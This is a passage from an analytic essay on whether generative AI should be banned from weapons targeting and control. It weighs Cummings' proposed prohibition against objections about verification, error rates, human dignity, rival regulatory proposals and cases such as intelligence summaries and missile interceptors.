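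Fujimoto and Benz find a closer parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Laboratories all over the world can do the relevant research, both companies and governments do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. After decades of negotiation, the convention still has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. A treaty on generative weapons could fail in the same way.

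The United States, however, had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed and without any means of checking on the Soviet Union. A government can likewise apply Cummings' prohibition to its own forces, because it decides what its contractors may deliver and can demand to see their code. The verification objection therefore applies to a treaty and has little force against a national rule. It also counts against her alternative of international testing, because a foreign government can't tell by looking at a drone whether it passed its tests.

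### Human error and average error rates

One objection to premise 1 is that people also make unpredictable errors, and armies do not ground their pilots for that. Heller (2023), a law article, argues that autonomous weapons could be legally and morally better than human soldiers. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), calls misidentification the leading cause of inadvertent attacks in combat and says that better recognition software could reduce it. On this view, the right test is whether the weapon makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

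One bill would write a version of this test into law. congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Senator Elissa Slotkin that would forbid autonomous lethal force unless the defense secretary signed a waiver. Before using certain waivers, the Pentagon would need evidence that the AI's error rate was no higher than the documented human rate. If an army records only some of its soldiers' mistakes, the documented rate will be too low, and a carefully tested weapon will have to be better than people to pass. A weapon could also pass by equaling the human rate, which is less than Cummings asked for in 2019.

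A related objection is that knowing an AI's average error rate is enough. Regulators approve medicines that will seriously harm one patient in 10,000 without knowing which one. But the patient can weigh the risk and hopes to benefit, while the family in the farm truck has no choice and gains nothing. Commanders also have a practical reason to want more than an average.

Suppose an army sends out 200 drones a day, each to attack one vehicle, and they attack the wrong vehicle 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, there will be about two wrong attacks on a typical day and almost never more than ten. But if every error comes from one condition, such as low sun on snow, which occurs on one day in 100 and makes every drone attack the wrong vehicle, there will be 200 wrong attacks on that day and none on the other 99. The average is still two a day, but in the second case, the army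 could prevent all the errors by grounding the drones in those conditions.

So commanders need to know how a drone's error rate changes with the conditions and how many drones could fail together, not which vehicle a drone will misidentify. Premise 1 is easier to defend in that form, which is close to Cummings' suggestion that developers find out whether tunnels make self-driving cars hallucinate. Revising the premise also changes the conclusion, because testers can measure both for one system without waiting for a general theory of hallucinations. A system that passed could then enter service while the others stayed out.

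The tests would have to include an enemy trying to create the bad conditions. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), another proposed law, would require an independent team to try to manipulate any weapon that selects and attacks targets without supervision. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would then have to certify the weapon. This is close to what Cummings asked for in 2019, but the director's office has lost about half its staff.

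### The duty to use a better weapon

Cummings wrote in Technology and Society in 2019 that "we have an obligation" to use an autonomous weapon if it could be shown to outperform people against moving targets. She was concerned for pilots as well as victims, because she believes that nobody who accidentally kills the wrong person ever fully recovers.

This argument has some merit. A commander who could destroy a target with either of two weapons, and who picks the one more likely to kill bystanders without a good reason, has done wrong. The laws of war already require attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing their weapons. But this duty applies only if the attack itself is justified. If waiting a day would allow civilians to leave, having a more accurate drone does not justify striking now.

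A weapon with a lower error rate can also lead to more deaths if armies use it more often. Suppose pilots hit the wrong target in 2 percent of strikes and an autonomous weapon does so in 1 percent. If the army orders 300 strikes with the weapon instead of 100 with pilots because no pilot is at risk, the number of wrong strikes rises from two to three. Cummings recognized part of this problem when she wrote that such weapons might make leaders less inclined toward diplomacy. She therefore wanted senior officials to certify each target as well as the weapon, which would help only if they sometimes refused.

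The duty is also hard to reconcile with her prohibition. If a weapon that used generative AI made fewer mistakes than pilots, but unpredictable ones, commanders would have to use it under her 2019 argument but could not under her 2025 argument. She could reply that no trial is realistic enough to show that the weapon makes fewer mistakes. But then no trial could establish the duty either, and her 2019 argument would never apply to a weapon that relies on a neural network.

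### The view that machines should not decide to kill

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to that weapon even if it never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch holds that handing life-and-death decisions to machines violates human dignity. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons and argued that killing in war requires an attacker who can recognize the enemy as a person. In July, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced a House bill in *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The announcement includes a statement that no machine should have the power to decide on its own to kill a human being. The bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a flexible Pentagon phrase that may allow more than the statement suggests.

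Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, place autonomous weapons in the history of systematic killing. They argue that such weapons dehumanize both the people who kill and the people who are killed, partly because the killing becomes routine.

It is hard to say which machines "decide". In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow says it is hard to get too worried about a modern anti-tank mine, although it can tell a tank from a tractor and so in a sense chooses its target. He says it is easier to see something wrong with a model like Claude choosing whom to attack. Many weapons fall between these two. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles until an enemy switches on an air-defense radar, then crashes into the radar. Last summer a Russian drone that homed in on propane tanks killed three Ukrainian civilians at a gas station. News reports called the drone fully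 autonomous, but Sparrow was not sure, because a person had chosen the kind of target and roughly where to send the drone.

If a drone completed three million realistic and independent trials without a wrongful attack, testers could conclude with 95 percent confidence that its error rate was below one in a million. This would answer Cummings' 2019 objection to weapons that identify moving targets, and most people would think it answered her 2025 objection too. It would not answer Sparrow, because his objection does not depend on the error rate. For the same reason, he would not have to change his mind if a trial showed that human operators made more mistakes than the drone.

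Experiments can inform parts of the moral argument, such as whether operators become callous or whether they really think about an attack before approving it. But no experiment can establish whether a person has a right not to die by a machine's decision.

Defenders of accurate weapons can argue that upholding this right might lead to more civilian deaths. If human operators would kill 20 civilians in a campaign and a machine would kill 5, requiring people to decide would mean 15 more deaths. They can add that an artillery crew shelling map coordinates doesn't recognize anyone's humanity either. Supporters of the rule can answer that people accept similar trade-offs elsewhere. Many would refuse to let a program sentence criminals even if it convicted fewer innocent people than judges do, because they think a person should answer for the decision. I think the additional deaths matter more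 when the gap is large and well established. Nobody has yet established such a gap for weapons that choose among moving targets, so the two camps can support the same restrictions for different reasons. They would disagree once a weapon passed its tests, because Sparrow's prohibition, unlike Cummings', would still apply.

Some writers take a position between the two. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons that no human supervises but accept, under restrictive conditions, some that a person can stop. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, thinks autonomous weapons don't inherently violate the laws of war, but would add a legal requirement for meaningful human control. Both proposals depend on the supervisor having enough time and information to intervene.

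### Other proposals for military AI

Several researchers share Cummings' worries about reliability but would respond differently. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, want extra oversight for any military system that uses machine learning to help choose targets or advise on lethal force, if its dependence on machine learning creates risks such as misidentification. This oversight would apply whether or not a person supervises the system.

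| Proposal | AI it covers | What it would forbid | What it would require otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cummings, 2025 | Generative AI | Any role in controlling or targeting weapons | Research on hallucinations, and test ranges |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Machine learning that selects targets or advises on lethal force | AI that decides on nuclear launches or commands soldiers | Shared standards for testing |
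| Boulanin | Generative AI in weapons | Using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and control | Limits on targets, time and area, and new checks after major updates |
| Fujimoto and Benz | Military AI that could cause a catastrophe | Nothing specific yet | Joint research by AI and arms-control experts |

Simmons-Edler and colleagues cover more systems than Cummings' 2025 proposal but restrict most of them less. Their criteria include a drone's ordinary vision network, which is not generative, and Maven, which only advises. The criteria exclude the older Harpy because its simple tracking is predictable. A system that meets the criteria could still enter service if it passed its tests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues care more about how well a system performs in realistic conditions than about whether anyone can explain its reasoning. For example, they would reject a targeting model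 that works in forests but fails in deserts, but could accept one that works in both even if nobody can explain how.

They make exceptions for nuclear launch decisions and for "AI generals", meaning systems that give orders to human soldiers. The nuclear exception is easy to defend, since one error could be catastrophic and nobody can run a realistic trial. The exception for AI generals is harder to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. They argue that models hallucinate and people trust them too much, but both problems also affect software that advises on targets, which they would allow after testing. An order to move a platoon may also endanger fewer people than a recommendation to bomb a building.

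They would leave the standards to a voluntary group of countries, which could revise them as the technology changed. Each government would test its own weapons and keep the details secret. This avoids Daley's problem of inspectors learning too much, but only because other countries would mostly have to trust each government's report of its own results.

Boulanin rejects accepting the risk of generative AI in weapons, because the technology is too unreliable, and avoiding it through a pause, because the major powers would not agree to one. He would instead reduce the risk by restricting where, when and against what a weapon may operate, much as the Red Cross has proposed for autonomous weapons in general. He also thought in 2025 that ordinary military standards would probably keep generative AI out of weapons for some time. If so, his approach would differ in practice from Cummings' when a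 government was tempted to lower its standards, because a formal prohibition would make that harder to do quietly.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, think that AI researchers must help lead arms control because its existing methods don't work for AI. They suggest monitoring the computing power that militaries use, on the untested hypothesis that computing power is a better measure of danger in military AI than in other AI. This might work for the huge models that advise commanders, but it would be of little use for a small model on a drone, which needs far less computing power. They concede that it may be too early for a treaty, and recommend that governments begin by telling one another more about their military AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* likewise accepts that a complete ban on autonomous weapons may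 be unrealistic and argues for narrower rules.

### Three cases at the boundary

Premise 1 may apply even to a language model that summarizes intelligence and doesn't select targets. Suppose an officer asks a model to summarize 200 reports about a building in one page, and the summary leaves out a clinic on the ground floor that only one report mentions. The officer can check every sentence on the page and still not discover the clinic. BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* describes a paper arguing that if an AI agent chooses the evidence, the person who presses the button is not the one who made the decision.

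This omission is harder to catch than a mistranslation, but another analyst could search the original reports for signs of civilians without reading the summary, and auditors could compare a sample of summaries with their sources. Planners of a strike on a building usually have time for both. When they do, premise 3 is false and the argument doesn't justify a prohibition, though it does justify a rule against approving a target from the summary alone. Boulanin also expects generative AI to spread in intelligence work sooner than in weapons, and cites reports that the American and Israeli militaries have already used GPT-4 to process intelligence.

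Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, a language model ranks them, and officers have time to examine the top 100. If they have a recent photograph, they can remove a school from those 100. Their review limits the harm from ranking errors, because targets ranked below the top 100 are not attacked. How much it limits the harm depends on how carefully the officers examine each target and whether they stop at 100.

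Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a report in The New Yorker that a person using Maven needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Five seconds might stop someone from clicking by reflex, but nobody can compare photographs in that time. At that pace, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in less than an hour and a half.

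Khlaaf is right that in such a process the adviser is hardly different from an autonomous weapon, and Cummings' prohibition should apply to it. The prohibition should not apply if officers check each target against separate, current evidence and can show how many planted errors they catch. A government that can't enforce this during a war, when commanders want more targets every day, would do better to keep the model from ranking targets.

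When a model steers an interceptor, premise 3 is plainly true, because nobody can supervise each correction to the interceptor's course. But not firing is no longer the safe choice. Suppose 100 rockets are heading for a town, each one that gets through kills one person on average, and the existing system stops 80 of them. A generative system that stopped 95 would save 15 more lives. If it also shot down one more friendly aircraft, killing its crew of two, it would still save 13 more lives overall. Refusing to use it because nobody could predict its errors would therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented.

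The moral objection is weaker in this case too, since the intended target is a rocket rather than a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that milder forms of human control may be enough for some defensive systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt time-critical defenses from its five-second rule. Someone would still need to decide when to switch the system on and to keep aircraft out of the area, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 show.

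In practice, a language model would be a poor choice for steering. A ballistic missile can travel more than a kilometer in a second, and the language models that Anthropic's researchers connected to robots in 2026 could make less than one correction in that time. Conventional guidance software is much faster, and engineers can read its rules, so a prohibition would have little downside today. Generative AI would more plausibly help judge whether an approaching object is hostile, which is closer to what Anduril and OpenAI announced in 2024. Testers could compare such a system with the existing one by counting the rockets it lets through and the friendly aircraft it attacks. If it did clearly better in realistic trials, including some against an enemy trying to fool it, premise 1 would be a bad reason to leave the town with the worse defense.
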